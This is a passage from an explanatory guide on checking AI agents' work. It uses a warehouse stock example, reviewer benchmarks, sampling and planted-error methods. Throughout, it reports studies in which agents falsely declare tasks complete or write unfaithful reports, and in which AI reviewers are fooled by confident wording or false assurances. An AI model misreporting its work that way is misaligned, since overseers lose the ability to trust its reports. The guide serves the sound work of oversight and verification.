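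The warehouse agent could make the same mistakes. It might take "order accepted" to mean that the gloves are on the shelf, or see that aisle 7 holds 600 items and conclude that the gloves are among them.

Telling agents exactly what the check requires helps them do the work. In a further comparison by Orzechowski and colleagues, agents that received the exact target, condition and deadline violated the agreement in eight of 56 trials, compared with 23 of 56 for agents given the original instructions. But in six of those eight trials they still reported the task as complete, so better instructions didn't remove the need for a check.

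Even an accurate check of the system itself can mislead if it is made at the wrong moment. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairing live business software. In one variant, a process that the agent could not reach reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 episodes, the agent reported that the fault was fixed. Each time, it had tested the database by writing to it, and the write had succeeded just before the fault came back. In the other six, it reported the fault as unresolved.

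The same agent configuration made the repair in all 17 episodes of the ordinary version of the task and reported it correctly. Fu and colleagues treat the test as evidence about their verifier, which rejected all 11 false reports, rather than about how often agents make such mistakes.

Repairs that fail later were common in the main benchmark as well. In 782 of 1,948 failures, a change was in place when the agent declared the job finished but did not hold up after a restart or when the fault was next triggered. To catch these, the researchers watched each system for 180 seconds under fresh traffic and also restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again.

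Suppose the warehouse has an old program that copies last month's stock figures into the table at 2 am. At 4 pm the agent corrects the count of safety goggles from 12 to zero, reads the table again, finds zero and reports the correction. At 2 am the program changes the count back to 12. The agent could repeat this every day and pass its own check every time. The check has to cover at least one full cycle of anything that might undo the work, so here somebody should read the table after 2 am.

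More checking by the agent isn't necessarily a substitute for checking the world itself. Among attempts in which the agent had made every correct repair, 63% passed when it made fewer than five read-only checks and 52% passed when it made nine or more. Difficult cases may have prompted more checks, but if so, the extra checks didn't make up for the difficulty.

### Letting the check decide when a task is finished

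Much of the software that runs agents uses the model's own words to decide whether to continue. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, describe a telecoms task that required a data speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the agent declared the task complete and the software stopped.

A system's report of its progress can change even when the progress doesn't. In one experiment, researchers took away the tool for an unfinished step and told the model that another system would handle it. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of responses. Some models may have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do themselves. A warehouse agent might likewise pass a late delivery to the supplier's help desk and mark the restocking as done.

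Wang and colleagues then tried several stopping rules on two-step tasks, with eight models and 576 attempts per rule. Under the strictest rule, the software ended the session if the model's messages lacked a required status marker. Only 40.8% of tasks succeeded. Missing markers ended 22.7% of attempts before the work was done, while false completion markers ended 1.6%.

Under another rule, the software took the task's status from system events, such as whether a step had run successfully, and ignored the model's account. A missing marker or a false claim could then no longer end the task. But success still depended on the message that told the agent to carry on. When the message allowed the agent to use default values for missing details, 81.1% of attempts succeeded. Without that permission, 40.8% succeeded and 59.0% stalled. The rules also differed in other ways, so the researchers present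 these figures as a comparison of whole configurations, not as the effect of the rule alone.

Orzechowski and colleagues also used their check to decide what the software did next. The software released a completion report only after the check had passed. If the check failed but the agent had sent a valid request in time, the software waited for the service to catch up. Otherwise, it called the agent again with the correct target. Some models, for instance, had given a site's everyday name instead of the internal code the service needed. The service accepted those calls without moving the file, so waiting would not have helped.

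Of 112 copying trials under this system, 109 ended in a verified completion, including 82 in which the first attempt had failed. The other three were reported as unverified. Later readings contradicted none of the 109, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to 3.4%. For the two models with billing records, the extra work added 5% to 17% to the model's cost. The first missed deadline stayed on record even when the task succeeded later. A warehouse should keep the same record, because otherwise a supplier who is always two days late would look as reliable as one who is never late.

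### Matching the stock table against three other sources

The manager has three sources that the agent doesn't write: the invoices that suppliers send straight to the accounts department, the till records from the trade counter where customers buy, and a clerk's count of the stock on the shelf. Each can be wrong and covers only part of what happens to the goods.

Suppose the clerk counted 40 boxes of gloves on 1 March and customers then bought all 40, leaving the table at zero. The agent's first order of 48 boxes went to the wrong bay. Its second order of 48 reached the shelf, and the agent entered it in the table. The table now lists 48 boxes and the clerk counts 48 on the shelf, although another 48 are still in the loading bay.

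The invoices expose the error, because the supplier has billed for 96 boxes and the table has only 48 coming in. The manager can also work out how many boxes there should be without using the table at all:

last count + invoiced deliveries − till sales = 40 + 96 − 40 = 96.

The shelf holds 48 boxes, so she has 48 to look for. The next table shows which comparisons would expose this and other errors. The last column compares the formula's result with the shelf count.

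| Error | Table and invoices | Table and till | Table and shelf | Formula and shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery left at the wrong bay and never entered | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Supplier bills for 48 boxes but sends 40, and the agent enters 48 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sale at the till that never reaches the table | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Picker takes five boxes without scanning them | No | No | Yes | Yes |
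| Cashier rings up gloves as goggles, and the table follows | No | No | Yes, for both products | Yes, for both products |
| Mice get into the gloves | No | No | No | No |

Another check is to compare invoices directly with till records. If the till shows 150 boxes sold when the warehouse has only ever had 136, somebody has rung up the wrong product or an invoice is missing.

A mismatch shows that at least one source is wrong, but not which one. If the invoice lists 48 boxes and the table 40, the agent may have made a mistake, or the supplier may have sent too few. The clerk can find out by counting the new boxes before anyone sells or moves them. If she finds 48, somebody should correct the table. If she finds 40, the table is right and the accounts department should dispute the bill. An agent that automatically changed the table to match the invoice would introduce an error if only 40 boxes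 had arrived.

The comparison must also use figures from the same moment. If the clerk counts 48 boxes at 10 am, customers buy three, and she opens the table at noon, she will see 45 and report an error that doesn't exist. She should write down the time of the count and compare it with the table as it stood then. Invoices may arrive days after the goods, so the accounts department should wait, perhaps a week, before treating an unmatched delivery as a problem.

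At one minute per line, a full count of 20,000 lines would take 333 hours, so the manager will usually count a sample and match the invoices and till records for every line. Some evidence suggests that outside counts are worthwhile. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (2025) cites an earlier study of a US retailer in which external audits reduced record errors and empty shelves and increased sales.

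### Two records from one scanner

Suppose a hand-held scanner at the delivery door feeds both the stock table and a log of goods received, but it is set up wrongly and counts a carton of 12 boxes as one box. When four cartons of gloves arrive, both records list four boxes instead of 48. The manager could compare the records and never find a difference. If the clerk counts the shelf with the same scanner, she will also get four.

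If a scanner makes errors in 1% of deliveries and the warehouse receives 2,000 a year, comparing the two records will miss all 20 errors. If two people instead record each delivery separately, and each makes a mistake 1% of the time, they would both be wrong about the same delivery once in 10,000 deliveries, or once every five years. Even then, they would usually write down different numbers. This assumes that nothing misleads them both, such as a wrong label on the carton.

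In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave a checking agent the original task and access to the saved files, but hid the main agent's account of its work. The checker caught a calendar import that had saved only 8 of 14 events, even though the downloaded copy was complete. But it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. In most of those, it could find no fault in the structure of the result and would have needed to know the right answer to detect the error. When it worked the answer out again from the same source, with the same interpretation, it got the same wrong value.

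The checker was still useful, since the system's average score fell from 61.6% to 57.5% without it. It didn't depend on the main agent's report, but it did depend on the source and on how the main agent had interpreted that source. Hiding the report is therefore only part of making a checker independent.

The manager can find shared causes like this by tracing each record back to the first person or device that observed the goods. If two records lead back to the same scanner, they count as one source. An invoice may have a similar weakness, because some suppliers may prepare it from the customer's order instead of from what they packed. The invoice would then match the agent's order even if that order was mistaken.

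### When the check can't settle the question

Some outcomes appear too late to check at the end of the task. If the agent recommends in March that the company drop a product line, the customers who wanted it may not leave until the summer. The manager can check immediately that the supplier has cancelled the contract, and schedule a later comparison of those customers' orders with last year's. Until she makes that comparison, she hasn't verified the decision, even if the cancellation went smoothly.

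Other claims have no outside source to check them against. If the agent turns down a new supplier because it expects late deliveries, nobody will see how punctual that supplier would have been. Stating the claim precisely doesn't solve this because, as *VerifierBench* (2026) points out, constructing a check doesn't mean anyone can get the evidence it needs. When the evidence is missing, the manager can label the claim "not verified" and require the agent to ask before making that kind of decision.

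A check can also pass because it tests the wrong thing. The copying check compared file sizes, so a corrupted file of the right size would have passed every time. A count of 48 boxes may be correct even though the supplier sent size 7 instead of size 9. In *Incident-Arena*, 340 attempts included every correct repair and passed the safety checks, but the service had still not recovered properly. Often, the fault had left duplicate records or a backlog of work. A check that looked only at whether the settings were right would have passed all 340 attempts.

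The formal guarantees some systems offer have the same limit. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) describes a procedure that lets an agent finish only when every required claim has passed its checks. The guarantee depends on the requirements matching what people wanted and the record of evidence being accurate.

A condition should also cover what must not change. The agent could put 48 boxes on the shelf by taking them from stock reserved for another customer or by ordering from an unapproved supplier, and counting the boxes on the shelf would not reveal either problem.

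Fu and colleagues tested each of their checks by running it once after a known correct repair and once after an agent that did nothing. Every check passed after the repair and failed when the agent had done nothing. The manager can test her check in much the same way, first on a shelf she knows is right and again after moving ten boxes to another aisle. This would reveal a check that always passes, but not a requirement that nobody thought to include.

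## Using a second AI system as reviewer

An end-state check covers only the conditions someone has written down, but a second AI system can look for other faults too. It can also read every report, which a busy manager can't. Claude Code's permission classifier is one such reviewer, though it judges single actions. The faults a reviewing model can find depend first on the information it is given.

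| The reviewer gets | What it can find | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|
| The Friday report alone | Contradictions within the report, such as two totals for one aisle | That 130 lines at zero should be 310 |
| The report, the stock table and the agent's log | The wrong 130, and the recount of aisle 12 that never happened | The 48 boxes of gloves at the wrong bay |
| All of these, plus the suppliers' delivery notes and tools to search them | The unrecorded gloves | Mice in the gloves |

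For software, the last row means giving the reviewer the program and letting it write and run its own tests.

### Catch rate and false alarms

A buyer needs to know a reviewer's false-alarm rate as well as its catch rate. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured both. They took 90 patches (small code changes meant to fix a reported problem) that AI agents had written for Django and that had passed the usual tests. Using stricter tests and a later recheck, they classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models, which could run the code, reviewed each patch at three effort settings. These settings control how much work a model does before it answers.

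Depending on the model and setting, the AI reviewers caught between 22% and 55% of the wrong patches and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort caught 29 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. Among Django patches that pass the usual tests, the stricter tests reject about 16.7%. If Opus 5.5 reviewed 1,000 patches with that share wrong, it would catch about 88 of the 167 wrong patches, accept the other 79 and reject about 48 correct ones. The share of accepted patches that are wrong would then be 9.1%, down from 16.7% without the review. If only ten of the 1,000 were wrong, it would catch about five and still reject about 57 correct ones.

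In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer's comments described the defect that made it wrong. Accepting the patch may sometimes have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, fixing the reported problem may not have required what the stricter test checks. Opus at high effort still accepted 8 of the other 23. A manager who sees only the word "pass" misses these warnings, so she should receive the comments too. Shen and colleagues did not analyse the comments on accepted correct patches, so it is unclear how many needless warnings she would also have to read.

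The effort setting also matters. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without recording any reasoning, and six of them were wrong. At medium effort, it caught 11 more wrong patches for about five cents more per review. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose software has this kind of reviewer check every code change, so they have an interest in reporting better results than these.

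### What people and a model find together

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test, CRBugBench, built from the history of 98 public software projects. It contains 1,000 code changes, each with a known bug. In half of them, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the developers merged the change. In the other half, people found the bug only after the merge, and the researchers traced the fix back to the change that had introduced it. The reviewing agent received the change, its description and the surrounding code, but was not told that there was a bug. It scored a hit if a majority of three AI judges decided that one of its top five comments described the bug.

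Claude Opus 5, the best of ten models, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards.

| | Caught by people before merging | Found by people only later | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the benchmark | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| People alone | 500 | 0 | 500 (50%) |
| Agent alone | 398 | 321 | 719 (71.9%) |
| People and agent together | 500 | 321 | 821 (82.1%) |

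The 50% score for people comes from the benchmark's mix of bugs, not from a measured catch rate. The researchers included 500 bugs of each kind, so people would score 50% however well or badly they had reviewed. With 800 bugs of the first kind and 200 of the second, the same agent would score 76.5%, people 80% and both together 92.8%. The table therefore can't show whether the agent reviews better than people do. The researchers say their search found nearly equal numbers of the two kinds, but the search limited how many of each it took from a project. Neither group includes bugs that nobody has found.

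The agent's catch rates for the two groups of bugs do not depend on that choice. It missed 20.4% of the bugs that people had caught and 35.8% of those that people had missed, so it tended to miss the same bugs they did. If its misses had been independent of theirs, it would have missed about 28.1% of each group, and together they would have found 1 − 0.5 × 0.281 = 86.0% of the bugs. About 140 bugs would then have got past both, but the actual number was 179.

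The most likely reason is that some bugs are hard for everyone to find. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it took knowledge from outside those lines. Six leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but described the bug correctly in only 56.2%. The agents had the tools to run code but did so in only 8% of their steps.

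Even the 82.1% holds only if people would still find the same bugs with an agent's comments to read. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and saved no time.

CRBugBench doesn't report a false-alarm rate. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review, and nobody counted how many were mistaken. The agents also did up to 25.5% worse on two large private code collections at one company. Fewer of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap. A company should therefore expect a score below the benchmark's top 71.9% on its own code until it has tested the agents there. The figures may also become outdated quickly, since the top score rose from 47.7% with a model from February 2026 to its current level with one from July.

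### Blind spots that reviewers share

Suppose that 30% of the errors in the warehouse agent's reports come from a stock table that the reviewer also relies on, and that the reviewer misses all of these but catches 90% of the others. It then catches 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of all errors. Adding a second reviewer with the same catch rate that relies on the same table raises the total to at most 0.7 × (1 − 0.1²) = 69%, compared with 1 − 0.37² = 86% if the two reviewers missed errors independently. No number of reviewers relying on that table could catch more than 70%.

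Reviewing code repeatedly has a similar limit. One review by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging. Combining three of its reviews raised this to 68.0%, at more than three times the cost. If the three reviews had missed bugs independently, together they would have found 96%. The agent that merged the reviews into one list may have dropped some good comments, but counting ten comments instead of five raised the figure to only 70.4%.

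Yang and colleagues found that combining reviews from different companies' models did no better than repeating reviews. Reviews from two OpenAI models and one Anthropic model together found 66.8% of the same set of bugs. Among bugs that people found only later, the mixed reviews found 52.8% and the repeated reviews found 53.6%.

That result doesn't settle whether the reviewer should come from a different model family than the agent that did the work. The changes in CRBugBench go back to 2015, long before AI agents wrote code, so the benchmark can't show whether a model is especially likely to miss its own family's mistakes. In Shen and colleagues' study, Opus at medium effort and the smaller Haiku at high effort accepted the same 21 of the 55 wrong patches, when about 13 would be expected if their misses were independent. Both are Anthropic models, but the overlap could equally come from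 difficult patches or doubtful labels, and the study tested no other company's models.

Most AI reviewers check work from their own product. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 AI-written changes with an AI review. The product that wrote the change also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with some changes receiving both kinds of review. Two different products may still run on the same model. The study did not measure how many bugs either kind of review caught.

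### Checking a report against the log

A reviewer with the agent's complete log can do well at the narrower task of finding unfaithful claims in the report. Yang and colleagues, who found such claims in over a third of sampled reports, also built a detector called FaithDetector. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with guidance on the kinds of error they had seen, such as a test result from the wrong version. They ran it on 419 randomly sampled reports. For comparison, they gave the same model the same reports and logs and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

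FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, and the plain request scored 80.42%. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of two F1 scores, one for spotting unfaithful claims and one for recognising faithful ones. An F1 score combines the catch rate R with the precision P, which is the share of alarms that are right. The formula is 2PR / (P + R), so the score is low if either R or P is low.

| | Catch rate for unfaithful claims | Precision of alarms | F1, unfaithful | F1, faithful | Macro-F1 |
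|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 86.98% | 90.93% | 88.91% | 97.21% | 93.06% |
| Plain request | 59.71% | 78.75% | 67.92% | 92.93% | 80.42% |

The practical difference between the two methods is larger than the difference in their averages, because both recognise faithful claims easily. The plain request missed about 40% of the unfaithful claims, while FaithDetector missed about 13%.

FaithDetector's precision would be lower where false claims are rarer than in this test. The published rates imply that about a fifth of the test's claims were unfaithful, and the detector wrongly flagged 2.24% of the faithful ones. If the warehouse agent makes 1,000 claims in a year of Friday reports and 20 are false, the detector would catch about 17 of them and raise about 22 false alarms. More than half of those 39 alarms would be wrong, but the manager would have fewer than one a week to check.

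The detector would probably score lower on other data. The researchers took the test reports from the same collection of coding sessions as the examples used to develop the detector, although they kept the sessions separate. They left out claims they couldn't confirm or refute from the records, which are probably the harder ones. They also acknowledge that their own labels may share the detector's errors, and that nobody has tested the detector inside a company. A warehouse log differs even more from these coding sessions, and it may not record enough to support or contradict a claim.

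### Confident wording and false assurances

Other studies show how easily the contents of a record can mislead a reviewing model. Advani gave five models the records of customer-service runs and asked whether the agent had completed its task. Each model's score was how often it found a random false success more doubtful than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. No model scored above 65% with any instructions, even when given the full task requirements. The models took confident closing language as proof of completion. The three models that Advani examined more closely rated failed runs 27 to 36 points higher (out of 100) for completion when the runs ended with words such as "successfully" than when the agent admitted failure.

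Hiding the agent's last message helped four of the five models, but the best still scored only 64.0%. With all the agent's text removed, the best score was 60.5%, so the agent's wording is only part of the problem. In AppWorld, the judges saw a list of the agent's requests to apps and no closing message. The best score there was 54%, and the judges seemed to treat a long list as a sign of success. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better. None of the judges could query the database to see what had changed.

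Advani trained a small statistical classifier on labelled examples, and it scored 83% on customer-service tasks it had not seen. Advani reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%, but these figures are not comparable because the two tests contained different shares of false successes. The published rates imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's, where flagging 10% of runs can find at most 22% of them. The overall scores, 83% for the classifier and 64% for the judge, don't depend on that share, so the classifier probably is better. However, half of its flags were false alarms, and its score fell to 70% or below when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse.

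Assurances from another program can mislead a reviewer too. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to look for security holes in code, with notes from a code-analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others falsely assured the model that a missing safety check was present or falsely warned that an existing check was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances cut the detection of real holes by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often. A model has more reason to look for a check when told it is missing than when told it is present.

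The same thing happened in one CRBugBench task. Every model endorsed a faulty condition because a comment and the description of the change both stated what the code should have done. In the warehouse, the statement "aisle 12 recounted on Thursday" therefore needs more checking than "aisle 12 may be wrong".

Instructions to be careful help some models. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 detectable errors into 55 research manuscripts and had two models review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when told to cross-check the claims. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not seen. Both models were older, however. In CRBugBench, asking for a more thorough review raised GPT-5.6 Sol's catch rate by about five points and made almost no difference to Opus 5. The most promising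 of Liu and Gao's instructions failed when they repeated the test on new code.

Liu and Gao had more success when they asked the model, in a separate request, to check each of the tool's notes against the code, and then showed it which notes had failed. When the notes contained false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points on 300 new pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. A second model gained about half as much, which could be due to chance.

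### Choosing a reviewer

| Choice | Tested? |
|---|---|
| A different model family from the agent's | Not directly; mixing families found no more bugs than repeating one model |
| Hiding the agent's report from the reviewer | Yes, with older models and small gains |
| Checking each assurance separately | Yes, with a clear gain for one of two models |
| Requiring the reviewer to reproduce each fault | No |
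| Sending disagreements to a person | No |

A different family costs little to try, but it does not replace different evidence.

A reviewer can't check a report it isn't allowed to see, so the manager could use two reviews. One would check the orders and stock changes against outside records, without seeing the agent's account of them. The other would compare the Friday report with the log. Shen and colleagues withheld the agents' messages from every reviewer, so their study can't show whether withholding them helped.

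A reviewer that is required to give a reproduction must show the fault, for example by naming the delivery note that lists 48 boxes and the table that has none. The manager can then confirm the objection in a minute. In Shen and colleagues' study, 216 of the 232 rejections already included a reproduction, but the study didn't compare reviews with and without reproductions. The rule may not remove many false alarms. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 pointed to a real defect that the project's official repair also had, and only one pointed to a defect that did not occur. The rule could also lower the catch rate if a reviewer dropped justified suspicions that it couldn't demonstrate.

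Having a person settle only the disagreements saves time but misses the errors that the reviewer accepts. In the example of 1,000 patches, the reviewer rejects about 136. A person who reads only those could recover the 48 correct ones but would not see the 79 wrong patches that the reviewer accepted. To learn what the reviewer misses, a person also has to check some of the work it accepted. A third model may be a poor substitute for a person in settling disagreements. Alharbi had one model act as editor, reading each pair of reviews along with the manuscript. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepted every paper with an average score of at least 6.

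## Estimating how many errors get through: random samples and planted errors

Suppose pickers and customers complain about 12 wrong stock records in March. The manager can correct those 12, but she can't tell from them how many of the 20,000 records are wrong. There are about 120 if people report one wrong record in ten, and about 1,200 if they report one in a hundred. If complaints fall to six in April, the records may have improved, or the pickers may have tired of filling in the form.

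Searching where errors seem likely doesn't give an overall error rate either. A clerk who recounts the 50 lines she trusts least might find 20 wrong, but she can't infer much from that 40% about the other 19,950, which she skipped because she had less reason to doubt them. Her search is a good way to find records to correct, but to estimate a rate she has to choose lines without regard to whether anyone suspects them.

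### Drawing a random sample

The manager saves a copy of the stock table so nobody can quietly correct a line after the draw. A random-number generator then picks 300 lines, and the clerk counts all 300 without looking at the table. She can't swap a line on the top shelf for an easier one, because lines that are hard to reach may be wrong more often.

If six of the 300 are wrong, the best estimate is 2%, or 400 records in the whole table. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, or roughly 150 to 860 records.

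If a random sample of 300 records out of 20,000 contains no errors, some of the other 19,700 may still be wrong. When a share p of all records is wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, or 200 wrong records in 20,000. For any large error-free sample of n records, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The article advises surgeons to look at the upper limit instead of assuming that a technique with no recorded failures is safe.

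The upper bound is a poor estimate of the rate itself. Suppose a full count costs £5,000 and each wrong record costs the company £30. If the manager cautiously uses the upper bound of 200 wrong records, she expects finding them to save £6,000, so she orders the count. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such caution can backfire in later calculations. They prefer a Bayesian estimate, which starts from how likely each error rate seemed beforehand and updates it with the sample. If every rate had seemed equally likely, the expected rate after 300 correct records would be 1/302. That is about 66 wrong records, which would cost the company about £2,000, less than the cost of the count. Another common starting assumption, also meant to express ignorance, gives about half as many wrong records.

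Because such starting points can conflict, Winkler and colleagues recommend using whatever information is available. For the warehouse manager, that includes DeHoratius and Raman's finding that 65% of one retailer's stock records were inaccurate. Given that rate, 300 correct lines in a row should make her ask whether the clerk counted the shelves or copied the table.

### When the checker misses errors

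If 2% of records are wrong, a random sample of 150 contains at least one wrong record with probability 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. The clerk still has to recognise it. If she catches a share c of the wrong records she examines, each draw produces a caught error with probability p × c and produces none with probability 1 − pc. The chance of catching at least one error in n draws is therefore

1 − (1 − pc)^n.

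In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. A checker with that catch rate would have about a 34% chance of finding any errors in the 150 records. Someone who counts boxes should do far better, but someone who checks orders by reading them on a screen may not.

| Catch rate | Chance that 150 checks find an error, if 2% are wrong | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Upper bound after 300 checks find nothing |
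|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 149 | 1.0%, or 200 records |
| 60% | 84% | 249 | 1.7%, or 330 records |
| 13.6% | 34% | 1,100 | 7.3%, or 1,460 records |

The formula treats every error as equally easy to catch. If the checker always misses one kind, such as boxes with the wrong size of glove inside, c is zero for that kind and a larger sample will not help.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

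To use the formula, the manager needs to know c, which she can measure by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer finds. Software engineers have long used this method, which they attribute to Mills, to estimate how many bugs a program contains.

Suppose she plants 50 errors in a copy of the table. The reviewer finds 30 of them, along with 12 real errors. The estimated catch rate is 30/50, or 60%. If the reviewer finds real errors at the same rate, the 12 are 60% of the total, so there are 12/0.6 = 20 real errors and the reviewer missed 8.

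Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 46% to 72%, which puts the number of real errors between 17 and 26. The full range is wider, because chance also affects how many real errors the reviewer found. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) gives a method for calculating correct limits for the total. With only 20 planted errors, 12 of them found, the interval for the catch rate would run from 39% to 78%.

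The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, which may be the bigger weakness. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes but only 31% of those that depended on a definition at the bottom of the screen. If the manager planted only typing mistakes, the real errors were all of the harder kind, and 12 of them were caught, she would estimate a total of about 15 real errors when there were about 39.

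She can reduce this problem by copying errors that earlier random counts uncovered, in the same proportions: a delivery nobody entered, a carton recorded as a single box, two sizes swapped. Invented errors tend to be the ones that are easy to imagine, while these at least come from a sample that didn't depend on anyone noticing them.

The total number of errors can also be estimated without planting any, by having two reviewers check the same table separately. If the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, including 10 of the first reviewer's 20, the second seems to catch about half, so the total is about 15/0.5 = 30. This estimate is too low if both reviewers miss the same difficult errors, because their lists then overlap too much. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that the method underestimates the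 remaining faults because software development doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions. They improved the estimate by adding a correction based on experience.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

Many airports plant errors every day using threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners at European airports who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they resume work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At the airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats.

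The researchers had 51 professional screeners rate how real 600 of the images looked. The ratings implied that 34% of the airport's projected images had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

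If unrealistic images were the only problem, the 88% would still have some value. Even if screeners caught all of the 34% of images that were unrealistic, they caught about 82% of the rest ((0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66). But a person smuggling a weapon also tries to hide it, and may use one that is not in the software's library. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates among baggage screeners as high as 95%. The two figures come from different settings, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much projection overstates screeners' performance, but it is a reason not to treat a score on planted threats as the catch rate for real ones.

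Airports plant threats partly because people overlook things they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that the share of images with a target is well below 1% in cancer screening and baggage checks.

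Planting errors makes errors more common, which changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search screens full of letters for a T or an O. In one experiment, the researchers mixed 50 planted targets into 150 ordinary trials and showed the students the answer after each planted one. The students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets, compared with 68.0% when there were no planted ones. In another experiment, students who saw planted targets of only one letter got better at finding that letter but not the other.

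For the warehouse, this suggests planting every kind of error that matters, since practice at catching wrong quantities may not help the manager catch wrong suppliers. A catch rate measured during a month of planting also may not last once the planting stops. The manager can't easily avoid this by planting fewer errors. If she reviews 120 large orders a month and one in 200 is wrong, adding just five planted orders a month would raise the share of wrong ones from 0.5% to about 4.5%, and she would still need ten months to plant 50. An AI reviewer that judges each order separately, with no memory of earlier ones, can't learn from them that errors are rare, so it can be given hundreds of planted errors in a day, though they still have to be realistic.

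The benefit to reviewers themselves is less certain than the letter experiments suggest. Of the seven ways Wolfe's team tried to help people find rare targets, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve the catch rate over having two people screen. A manager who plants errors should therefore record false alarms as well as catches, and not count on reviewers improving.

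### Keeping planted errors out of live records

A planted error that reaches the live table is a real error, and somebody can forget to remove it or damage a neighbouring record while removing it. It is safest to plant errors only in a copy that the agent can't read and that no ordering software uses. Deleting the copy then removes them all at once.

Planting errors among orders awaiting approval is harder, because the manager has to believe that a planted order is genuine. The approval screen can show the order, but approving it must not send anything to a supplier or have any other effect, as in Anthropic's experiment. As soon as the manager decides, the software should tell her that the order was planted, before she rings the supplier or makes room on a shelf.

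Someone other than the reviewer should plant the errors and keep a list of the altered records with their original values. The accounts department could do this when the manager is the reviewer. At the end of each test, whoever planted the errors checks every item on the list against the live table. The agent must not see planted orders in its history, or it may use them in next month's forecast. The company should also leave them out of its figures for real errors.

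Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not when. If they discover this by accident, they may start dismissing real errors as tests. A reviewer who suspects a test should still have to report the error in the usual way.

### Checking costly decisions more often

A simple random sample mostly contains routine decisions, because most decisions are routine. If only 30 of the agent's 1,800 orders in a quarter exceed £5,000, a sample of 168 would include about three of them. The manager can instead use stratified sampling, which means dividing the orders into groups by value and drawing a separate random sample from each. For example, she might check one small order in 20, one medium order in five and every large one.

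| Value of order | Orders | Checked | Found wrong | Orders each stands for | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £2,000 | 1,440 | 72 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| £2,000 to £5,000 | 330 | 66 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Over £5,000 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 1,800 | 168 | 6 | | 33 |

Dividing the six errors by the 168 checks gives 3.6%, which is too high because she checked the riskier orders more often. Each error has to count for the number of orders its check represents. The one wrong small order stands for 20, and the weighted total is 33 wrong orders out of 1,800, or 1.8%. Riz à Porta and colleagues made the same kind of correction. They took a quarter of their images from threats that screeners had missed, far more than the share screeners actually miss, and adjusted the ratings to compensate.

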